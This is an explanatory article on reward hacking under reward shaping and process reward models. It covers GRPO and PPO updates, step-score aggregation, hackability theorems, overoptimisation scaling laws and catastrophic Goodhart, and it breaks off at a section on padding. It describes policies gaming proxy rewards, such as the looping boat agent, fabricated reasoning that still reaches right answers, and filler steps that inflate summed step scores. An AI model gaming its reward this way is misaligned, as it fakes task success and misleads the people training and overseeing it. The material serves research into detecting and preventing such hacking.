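# Reward Hacking under Complex Reward Shaping and Process Reward Models

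## Rewards, reward shaping and process reward models

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a scoring rule assigns it a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Reward shaping adds extra terms to the reward so that the system gets guidance more often. For language models, these terms often come from a process reward model (PRM), a second trained model that scores each step of a written solution. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward in a way that does not serve the designer's purpose, or harms it.

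Reward hacking is possible because the reward differs from the designer's purpose. The purpose, or true objective, might be a correct and soundly derived answer to a maths problem. No program measures that directly, so training maximises a stand-in, the proxy reward. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) uses "proxy" in this sense. Shaping terms and step scores are also part of the proxy.

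### One training update

Suppose a shop packs pens in boxes of 12. If Ana buys 5 boxes and gives away 17 pens, how many pens does she have left? The answer is 43.

The policy is the model being trained. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a rule that maps the problem and the steps so far to a next step. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in finer detail, as a rule for choosing the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Both rules give probabilities, so the same problem yields different solutions on different tries, and training makes use of that variety.

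One widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy generates a group of solutions to one problem. DeepSeek sampled 64 per problem, but this example uses eight. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the correct answer, 43, and 0 otherwise. This reward is verifiable because a program checks the answer, so no trained model has to estimate the reward.

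Suppose two of the eight solutions end in 43. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. GRPO then computes an advantage for each solution, a measure of how much better it scored than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The two correct solutions each get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, about +1.73, and the six wrong ones each get about −0.58. Every token in a solution receives that solution's advantage. The update then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable in their context and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability very far in a single update. The updated policy then generates the next batch.

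An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second network to predict the return, which is the total reward from a given point to the end of the solution. This prediction is the baseline, and the advantage is the actual return minus the baseline. When the only reward comes at the end, the return from every point in the solution equals that reward.

Designers usually add a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this stage of training. For one solution, the penalty is a coefficient β times the logarithm of the probability the policy gives the solution divided by the probability the reference model gives it. If the policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more probable than the reference does, the logarithm is 200 × ln 1.05, or about 9.8. With β at 0.04, the penalty is 0.39, a substantial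 deduction from a reward of 1. Some algorithms subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO's standard implementation puts it in the loss function, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

This update does not check whether a solution's reward was correct. *DeepSeekMath* notes that all such methods rely fully on the reward signal when they raise or lower the probability of a token.

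### Why designers add terms

A reward for the final answer alone is sparse, because a solution that may run to hundreds of tokens receives only one number. If all eight solutions to the pen problem are wrong, the mean reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the rewards. The advantages are also 0 if all eight are right. All-wrong groups are most common on hard problems, where guidance would help most.

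Even a mixed group gives crude guidance. Suppose a solution correctly computes 5 × 12 = 60 and then incorrectly writes 60 − 17 = 53. Its advantage of −0.58 applies equally to both steps. The unfair penalties tend to cancel only over many samples, since correct multiplications also appear in solutions that succeed. Researchers call this difficulty credit assignment, and Pan and colleagues trace it to sparse rewards that arrive only at the end.

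A final-answer reward also doesn't measure whether the reasoning is sound. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, ran the first broad comparison of final-answer and step-by-step feedback on a language task. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version was trained only on whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate human-written solutions. They got similar shares of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among solutions with correct answers, human raters found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the first model's and 11.4% of the second's. These rates of faulty reasoning are noisy. The first could be as low as 7.9% if both raters had to see the fault, or as high as 31.7% if one was enough. In a clear example from the paper, a solution about face masks states that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies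 by two, and gets the right answer.

Shaping terms are the usual response to both problems. A designer can give small rewards for intermediate progress, for following a format, or for steps that look sound, so that solutions with the same final result can score differently. In the pen problem, the group in which every solution is wrong becomes informative again if some solutions contain better steps than others.

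### What a process reward model takes in and gives out

A PRM takes the problem, the steps so far and the newest step, and returns a number for that step. In the notation of Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, with $p$ for the problem and $\tau_i$ for the *i*-th step:

$$r_i = R_\theta(p,\ \tau_{1:i-1},\ \tau_i)$$

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, usually with a number between 0 and 1, while an outcome reward model gives one score to the complete solution. Both are usually language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. A PRM doesn't need the correct answer as an input, so it can score problems that have no recorded answer. For the same reason, its step scores are estimates, whereas a verifiable reward comes from checking the answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that verifiable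 rewards had stopped models from gaming the reward for the final answer, and that a PRM lets them game the rewards for individual steps instead.

The way a solution is divided into steps determines how many scores it receives. In GSM8K, each line of text is a step. Other systems use rules to split solutions into steps, or train the policy to print a special separator.

Training labels have come from several sources, starting with human annotators. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake. Steps before it were labeled "correct", and that step and all later ones "incorrect". After cleaning, the dataset had 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method on a much larger scale with PRM800K, a public dataset of about 800,000 human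 step labels on competition-style problems. Current process supervision for language models originated in these two efforts. *DeepSeekMath* reports that roughly 20% of the labels in PRM800K are wrong, despite careful annotation.

Human labels are expensive, so researchers soon looked for a way to derive step labels from known final answers. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) cut a solution off after a given step and had another language model, the "completer", finish it eight times. The step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them do. If three of eight continuations from "5 × 12 = 60" arrive at 43, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. They trained their PRM on the hard labels, which were simpler to implement. Hard labels are lenient, since a step from which a continuation succeeds only one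 time in ten still has a 57% chance of being labelled 1. The procedure labelled about 170,000 GSM8K solutions and 270,000 solutions from MATH, a harder benchmark, without human marking. OmegaPRM later organised the sampling as a tree search and used binary search to find the first bad step with fewer continuations.

Some newer PRMs write an assessment before giving a score. GenPRM, which *PRO-Step* (2026) describes as the start of this approach, writes out its rationale and then labels the step correct or incorrect. Training such a model requires examples of written assessments, which for some systems, such as R-PRM, come from a stronger language model. The survey by Liu and colleagues calls these models generative and those that return only a number discriminative, but usage varies. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) applies "generative" to a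 model that only predicts a special marker for "no error", with the marker's probability serving as the step score.

Formal proof checkers are the latest source of step labels for training process reward models (PRMs). *LeanPRM* (2026) takes these labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each line of a proof, and uses them to train a PRM that scores steps written in ordinary prose.

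### Two quantities under one name

Human annotation and sampling measure different things when they are used to label a step. An annotator judges whether the reasoning so far is right, while sampling estimates how likely the solution up to and including that step is to end in the right answer. Liu and colleagues call these correctness and value, and note that a logically correct step does not necessarily have a higher chance of success.

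A step's correctness and its value can differ in either direction. In a hard algebra problem, a solver might expand an expression into forty terms. Every line is valid, but few continuations from there reach the end, so correctness is high and value is low. A solution to the pen problem might contain the false line "5 × 12 = 62". A capable completer will sometimes notice the error and redo the multiplication, and with a hard label, one recovery in eight completions is enough to mark the line as good. Other steps, such as "12 is an even number", are correct but don't change the chance of success.

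A step's value also depends on who finishes the solution, so the same step can receive different labels with different completers. A stronger completer recovers from more bad prefixes and completes more difficult ones. Correctness does not depend on the completer, at least in principle, but the instructions given to human labelers also blurred the distinction. Uesato and colleagues defined a major mistake as either a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo before reaching the answer, and the second criterion concerns the chance of reaching the answer, as value does.

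A reward model's name does not settle which quantity it estimates. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines an outcome reward model as one that estimates how likely a prefix is to lead to a correct answer. *Math-Shepherd* trains its *process* reward model to predict almost the same quantity. The main difference is that each training label comes from one finished solution for the outcome model and from eight fresh continuations for the process model.

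How much this matters depends on the task. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome-trained model agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. For grade-school arithmetic, recognising a sound step seems to have been easier than working out the final answer. They warned that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom produces a right answer. Some later PRMs avoid choosing between the two quantities by outputting both.

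### The combined objective

When a PRM supplies shaping terms, training usually keeps the final-answer reward and adds the step scores to it. Gao and colleagues write the objective in a form that covers many systems. For a question $q$ and a solution $s$ with $K$ steps, it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k \;+\; \text{Correct}(q,s) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(s \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid q)}\ \right]$$

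Here $r_k$ is the score of step $k$, and $\text{Correct}(q,s)$ is 1 or 0. The policy is $\pi$, the reference model is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and sampled solutions. The weight α sets how much the step scores count relative to the answer, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty.

Go back to the solution that ends in 53, and give it four steps:

1. There are 5 boxes of 12 pens. (0.9)
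2. 5 × 12 = 60. (0.9)
3. 60 − 17 = 53. (0.2)
4. Ana has 53 pens left. (0.5)

The step scores in brackets are invented, but their pattern is plausible. The first two are high, the third drops at the error, and the fourth partly recovers because the last line does follow from the one before. They add up to 2.5. With α at 0.1, the solution earns 0.25 from its steps and nothing for correctness, while a correct four-step solution scoring 0.9 on every step earns 0.36 plus 1 for the answer, or 1.36. If α is 1, the correct solution earns 4.6, of which 3.6 comes from the step scores and only 1 from the answer.

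The sum is one choice of aggregation, the rule that turns many step scores into one number. Here is the same faulty solution under each of the common rules:

| Aggregation rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 2.5 ÷ 4 | 0.625 |
| Minimum | lowest of the four | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.081 |
| Last score | score of step 4 | 0.5 |

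The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is free of error given that the earlier steps are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is free of error. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* uses the product. But if each score already covers everything so far, as a value estimate for the prefix does, multiplying counts an early error again at every later step, and the last score alone is the natural summary. Taking the minimum rates a solution by its worst step. Wang and colleagues ranked solutions this way, following Lightman and colleagues. The sum can't be interpreted as a probability. It appears in training because reinforcement learning defines the return as a sum of rewards, so using the score after each step as a reward automatically sums the scores.

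Step rewards also change which parts of a solution get credit. In PPO with a PRM, each step's return is the sum of the scores from that step onward: 2.5, 1.6, 0.7 and 0.5 for the solution above. GRPO first normalises the step scores against the group. It then gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its step onward, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains. Suppose the step scores across the group average 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The four scores become +1, +1, −2.5 and −1, and the advantages are −1.5, −2.5, −3.5 and −1. The faulty subtraction gets the largest penalty, as the designer intended, but the correct multiplication before it also gets −2.5 because its sum includes the subtraction's low score.

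### Choosing answers and training on scores

A PRM has two main uses, and success in one is weak evidence of success in the other. The older use, which puts less optimization pressure on the PRM, is selection, or best-of-N. A fixed policy generates N finished solutions, the PRM scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Wang and colleagues tested this on 500 MATH problems, with 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Taking the most common answer gave 39.4% accuracy, selecting with an outcome model gave 40.4%, and selecting with their PRM gave 44.5%.

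They also used the PRM as a training reward, given after every step. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an outcome model supplied the reward. These models are old and small by present standards, and their scores are only of historical interest. Early results like these made step scores look like a clearly better training signal. Later researchers are more cautious. Liu and colleagues find that PRMs often beat outcome models at selecting answers, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear.

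When a PRM is used only to select outputs, a score that is too high causes one bad selection without changing the policy. During training, the same mistake makes the overrated text more probable, so the error compounds as more of that text appears in the next batch and the PRM overrates it again.

The form of training also matters. Uesato and colleagues trained against their PRM without summing its scores. The policy proposed 96 candidates for the next step, the PRM selected the best, and this repeated for up to 15 steps. They then trained the policy to imitate the finished solutions. When the PRM also selected among final solutions, this training gave 12.9% wrong answers, compared with 14.1% for selection alone. The rates of faulty reasoning were similar (3.8% and 3.5%). Most of the benefit was therefore available without training against the PRM.

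In the combined objective, by contrast, training pushes the scores themselves upward over thousands of updates. The PRM learned from solutions that an earlier model wrote. As the policy changes, its text becomes less like those solutions, and the PRM has to extrapolate, as Pan and colleagues point out. They add that even a small rewording produces a state that was probably not in the PRM's training data, which helps explain why scores can shift a good deal when only the wording changes.

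## How an extra reward term changes which behaviour scores best

Designers add a shaping term to help a policy reach its goal sooner. But training maximises the total reward, and the behaviour with the highest total may never reach the goal. This happened in two early systems, both far simpler than a language model.

### A bicycle and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The rider went round in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, near the starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

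A lecture by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of positions leading to a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each move toward the goal makes a forward move worth 2, while a backward move is still worth −1, so one of each earns 1 in total. With no time limit and no discounting of later rewards, an agent that keeps moving back and forth eventually earns more than the goal's reward, and it can always increase its total by delaying its arrival. Without the bonus, each of these detours loses 2, so the direct route is best. One remedy is to subtract the same bonus for each move away from the goal, which is the idea behind the potential functions covered in a later section.

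OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and used it as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there, timing its turns to hit each one as it came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players.

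Accounts differ on what the boat's reward contained. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, and Yang and colleagues write that the agent also earned reward for winning. According to OpenAI, the game did not directly reward progress around the course. On that account, the boat had only the bonus, without the reward for arriving that Klassen's rider had. A reward for finishing would have made finishing score best only if it was worth more than the extra points available in the lagoon.

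### When a better proxy score can do harm

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer can rule out such outcomes in advance. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the average return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ for its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

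$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if there is a pair of policies, $\pi'$ and $\pi$, where moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. The definition doesn't depend on whether training would make that move.

Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that chooses which rooms of a house to clean. Suppose the owner cares only about the attic, so the true reward is 1 for the attic and 0 for the bedroom and kitchen. If the designer adds a bonus of 1 for the bedroom, the proxy is still unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Adding a bonus of 1 for the kitchen as well makes the proxy hackable, because cleaning the bedroom and kitchen now scores 2 while cleaning the attic scores 1. Skalse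 and colleagues drop rooms from the proxy instead of adding them, but the definition of hackability is symmetric and the hackable case is the same.

Whether a proxy can be hacked also depends on the sizes of the true rewards. If the true rewards for the three rooms are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more than both combined.

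Even the safe case above fails once the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. With only the bedroom bonus added, a robot that always cleans just the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the bedroom, and cleans the attic 40% of the time, scores higher on the proxy (1.4) but lower on the true reward (0.4).

The general reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it does each thing:

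$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the visit count, the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted if the designer discounts later rewards. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Return is linear in these counts, so each reward function defines one direction in which the score rises fastest. If two reward functions define different directions, some change in the counts raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. For the robot, 0.6 fewer attics and one more bedroom lowers the true reward by 0.6 and raises the proxy reward by 0.4. A policy that can adjust its counts a little in every direction can always make such a change.

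Skalse and colleagues prove that for the set of all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The same holds for the set of near-optimal policies and for the set of almost deterministic policies. A designer therefore can't avoid the result by arguing that training will visit only good policies.

A short proof covers policies that may toss a weighted coin at the start and then commit to one plan. If two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, they share a best policy and a worst one. Tossing a coin to choose between those two can give any average score in between. Suppose some other policy scores 70% of the way from worst to best on the proxy, but only 50% of the way on the true reward. Choosing the best policy 60% of the time and the worst otherwise would score higher than that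 policy on the true reward and lower on the proxy, which contradicts the assumption. So every policy must lie equally far along both scales, and the two rankings are identical.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general theorem. A world model is a learned simulation of how an environment responds to actions, and a policy trained inside one can exploit its errors much as it would exploit a faulty reward. The linear argument fails here because return is not linear in the probabilities of the environment's responses, so the proof uses the gradient of the return, which is the direction in which a small change to the policy raises the return fastest. If the gradients under the real environment and the world model point in different directions at any policy, some small change to that policy raises one return and lowers the other. The two returns rank all policies alike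 if the gradients point the same way everywhere. The proof covers any two ways of valuing policies, so the result for rewards is a special case.

Neither theorem strictly applies to a language model, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts and so can't adjust its behaviour in every direction independently. But the gradient argument works just as well for changes to parameters. If a small change to them raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, training could make that change.

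Finite sets of policies, such as the robot's eight possible choices of rooms, allow more safe proxies. Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward on such a set has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. They gradually change the reward until two policies tie, and stop before any pair reverses order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always do, and any proxy that separates the two ranks them either as the true reward does or in the opposite order.

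This guarantee means only that a safe proxy exists, and the designer's own bonuses may not form one, as the kitchen bonus illustrates. For world models, even this guarantee fails, so the 2026 paper also bounds how large a harmful reversal can be, in terms of the model's error and how far ahead the policy plans. The bound grows as 100 times the error with an effective horizon of 10 steps, and as 10,000 times the error with 100 steps.

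A hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. The definition also includes complex behaviours that score low on the proxy and high on the true reward, which training is unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which probably won't solve climate change in the process. They cite experiments by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt, who built faulty proxies by hand for several environments and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

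### Does each new term make hacking easier?

Yang and colleagues argue that each extra shaping component gives the policy another way to exploit the reward, and that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they have fewer degrees of freedom. This is plausible by analogy with software, where longer programs tend to have more bugs.

A small calculation is a useful test. Let a correct answer pay 1, and let each of *m* bonuses pay 0.1 whether or not the answer is correct. Honest solving is right 60% of the time and earns 40% of the bonuses along the way. Bonus-chasing is right only 20% of the time but earns every bonus. The expected rewards are

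$$\text{honest} = 0.6 + 0.04m, \qquad \text{chasing} = 0.2 + 0.1m.$$

Chasing scores best when 0.06*m* is greater than 0.4, which first happens at *m* = 7. This supports the claim so far, but adding bonuses at 0.1 each increases both the number of terms and their maximum total. The last two columns below hold the total at 0.6 and divide it equally among the bonuses.

| Number of bonuses | Honest, 0.1 per bonus | Chasing, 0.1 per bonus | Honest, 0.6 in total | Chasing, 0.6 in total |
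|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1.40 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The number of bonuses makes no difference if their total is fixed. Chasing bonuses scores higher than honest solving only if that total exceeds two-thirds, which a single bonus of 0.7 does. The result depends on how much reward the policy can collect without being correct. If the designer gives the same 0.6 only for correct answers, and each behaviour earns its bonuses equally often on right and wrong answers, honest solving scores 0.74 and chasing scores 0.32.

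The combined size of the bonuses also limits how much accuracy can be lost. If the bonuses add between 0 and *B* to the reward for each solution, a policy with a higher total reward than another can have a correctness reward at most *B* lower. When *B* is 0.05, its accuracy can be at most 5 percentage points lower, however many bonuses there are. Its accuracy could be zero if *B* is 2, even if the other policy gets every answer right.

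Adding terms makes it more likely that at least one exploit exists. Suppose each term has an independent 10% chance of containing a loophole. The chance of at least one loophole is 52% with seven terms and 88% with twenty. But if the total reward is fixed, each loophole yields less reward as terms are added, and the expected reward available through loopholes stays at 10% of the total. Yang and colleagues are therefore right that more terms create more surfaces to exploit, but the expected reward from exploiting them grows only if the designer adds new terms without shrinking the old ones.

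### What "complex" can mean

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "complex", which can refer to at least four properties of a reward. The reward may have more terms, as in the calculation above, or it may be denser, meaning that the agent receives it more often. Its criteria may be more abstract, such as "the reasoning is sound" instead of "the answer is 43". The score may also come from a trained model instead of a fixed rule.

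These properties can vary separately. The boat's reward was a single, concrete score that a program computed by a fixed rule, but it was dense, and the agent could collect the same rewards repeatedly. A reward model that scores only the finished essay gives a sparse reward with one term, but its criteria are abstract and its judgement is learned. A designer who adds a PRM to a final-answer reward changes all four properties at once. If hacking then increases, the designer can't tell from that comparison which change was responsible.

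A simple reward is not always safer, either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that hacking arises because designers compress a rich objective into a score with too little detail, so very different behaviours receive the same reward. For example, a final-answer reward gives a correct answer the same score whether the reasoning behind it is sound or fabricated. An added term can distinguish the two.

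The two arguments are compatible. A new term helps if it lowers the reward for bad solutions relative to good ones, and does harm if bad solutions can earn it more easily than good ones. The designer has to find out which is true of the solutions training will produce, and those may differ greatly from the ones available when the designer wrote the term.

Additional scorers can also be a defence when they all measure the same thing. If several reward models score whether a step is correct and their errors differ, averaging the scores cancels part of the error. Taking the lowest score is stricter, since a bad step then scores well only if every model overrates it. Separate bonuses for length, format and tone work differently, because the policy can earn one without the others. The defence weakens if the models share errors, which is likely if they were trained on similar data.

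### Why training finds rare exploits

A policy might produce a given exploit once in a thousand solutions. If the exploit gets the highest score whenever it appears, best-of-N selection will choose it less than 1% of the time with 8 samples and 63% of the time with 1,000.

Reinforcement learning needs fewer samples at once, because each update makes a successful exploit more common. With GRPO and groups of 64 solutions, about 6% of groups would contain this exploit. If the exploit earns a reward of 1 in one of those groups and the other 63 solutions earn 0, its advantage is about +7.9, compared with +1.73 for each of the two correct solutions in the pen problem. GRPO gives rare successes especially large advantages, which helps when the success is a correct solution to a hard problem. The same formula applies to exploits, so an exploit can spread even if the policy doesn't understand the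 scorer or search for its faults.

Selection also goes wrong without any dramatic exploit. If a score is true quality plus random error, the highest-scoring output probably combines good quality with a lucky error. Leo Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected size of the effect. If quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, an output with score $\hat{x}$ has expected quality

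$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

When quality and error have equal variance, an output with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. Averaging four scorers with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, which raises expected quality from 0.5 to 0.8 of the score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the fraction rises only to 0.62, and it cannot exceed 0.67 however many scorers are averaged. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier work in which combining reward models, or deliberately giving lower scores under uncertainty, reduced the harm from overoptimisation.

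In this simple model, quality still rises with the score, but by less than the score does. Random error of this kind therefore can't explain why training sometimes makes outputs worse. That requires the relationship between score and quality to change as the outputs change. Leo Gao and his co-authors give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra words help.

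### The overoptimisation curves

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Leo Gao and his co-authors, then at OpenAI, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called its scores the gold reward and treated them as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

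The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gold scores closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α measures the early gain and β the later loss, and both depend on the proxy and the method. Under the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

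Larger proxy models and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy did not overoptimise more, although the team tried only two sizes. Surprisingly, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. The authors warned that this finding might depend heavily on their settings.

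These were GPT-3 models, so the specific numbers are dated. The reward was also a single learned score for a whole response. The results are therefore evidence that a learned scorer can fail when a model is optimised against it, even if the reward has only one term. They don't test whether adding terms makes the problem worse.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

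Aouad and colleagues worked out how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation. More data helps, but slowly. By this formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 11%.

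### When a KL penalty fails

Overoptimisation can set in as the policy moves away from the reference model. Penalising that movement may prevent it, depending on how often the reward contains very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and compares light-tailed with heavy-tailed errors. The probability of an extreme value falls at least exponentially with its size when the error is light-tailed, but more slowly when it is heavy-tailed, so very large errors are then rare but not vanishingly rare.

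The difference matters because KL divergence depends mostly on how often the policy behaves unusually, and only weakly on how much reward it gains by doing so. Suppose a policy produces one overrated output with probability $a$, while the reference model produces it with a much smaller probability $q$. This adds roughly $a\log(a/q)$ to the KL divergence. If the reward overrates this output by $t$, then choosing $a = 10/t$ raises the average reward by 10 for any $t$.

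| Size of the error, *t* | KL cost if *q* = 1/*t*³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if *q* = e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 0.02 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0003 | about 10 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same 10 points of reward for almost no penalty by producing more extreme outputs less often. Nearly all its other outputs can stay the same, so the gain brings no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost zero KL divergence from the reference model, with no more true utility than that model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

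In theory, if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches ever higher true utility as the penalty weakens. Independence is a strong assumption, and the researchers think real reward models violate it. For example, a reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors on answers whose length also makes them worse.

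They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A targeted search for overrated text also found no string that raised reward enough to justify the KL divergence. If a policy produced the best string from this search 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be about 13, and average reward would rise by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the two models but are weaker evidence about later scorers, and the distribution of scores is only an indirect sign of the distribution of errors.

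Bounding the reward prevents the catastrophic case, because no output can then be overrated by an enormous amount. It doesn't prevent ordinary hacking, since every reward in the bonus example was bounded and chasing the bonus could still score best. A single step score between 0 and 1 is bounded, but a sum of step scores is bounded only if the number of steps is too.

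## Adding up step scores: padding, repetition and thinking without solving

When a PRM scores every step between 0 and 1 and training adds the scores up, each extra step raises the return, whatever the step contains. A poor score only makes the increase smaller. Suppose a correct answer adds 5 to the return and an empty filler step adds 0.15. Then 34 filler steps add 5.10, more than the correct answer does. A policy that has already found the right answer also gains from adding filler, so the summed reward never favors stopping.

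The KL penalty only weakly discourages filler. With a coefficient of 0.1, a filler step that scores 0.15 still raises the net reward as long as the policy makes it less than about 4.5 times as probable as the reference model does, because 0.1 × ln 4.5 is about 0.15. Language models also tend to continue a repetition once it starts, so after the first few fillers, the reference model itself would often produce another, and the penalty on each new one shrinks.

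This problem appeared earlier in adversarial imitation learning, where a trained network scores how closely each action resembles an expert's and the agent receives that score as its reward. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes agents that kept collecting positive rewards without attempting the task. A positive reward at every step encourages an agent to prolong the episode, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) warns that the agent may loop to collect more reward. Rewards that are always negative instead encourage it to finish quickly, whether or not the task is done. Both tendencies also appear in language models.

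### Padding with empty steps

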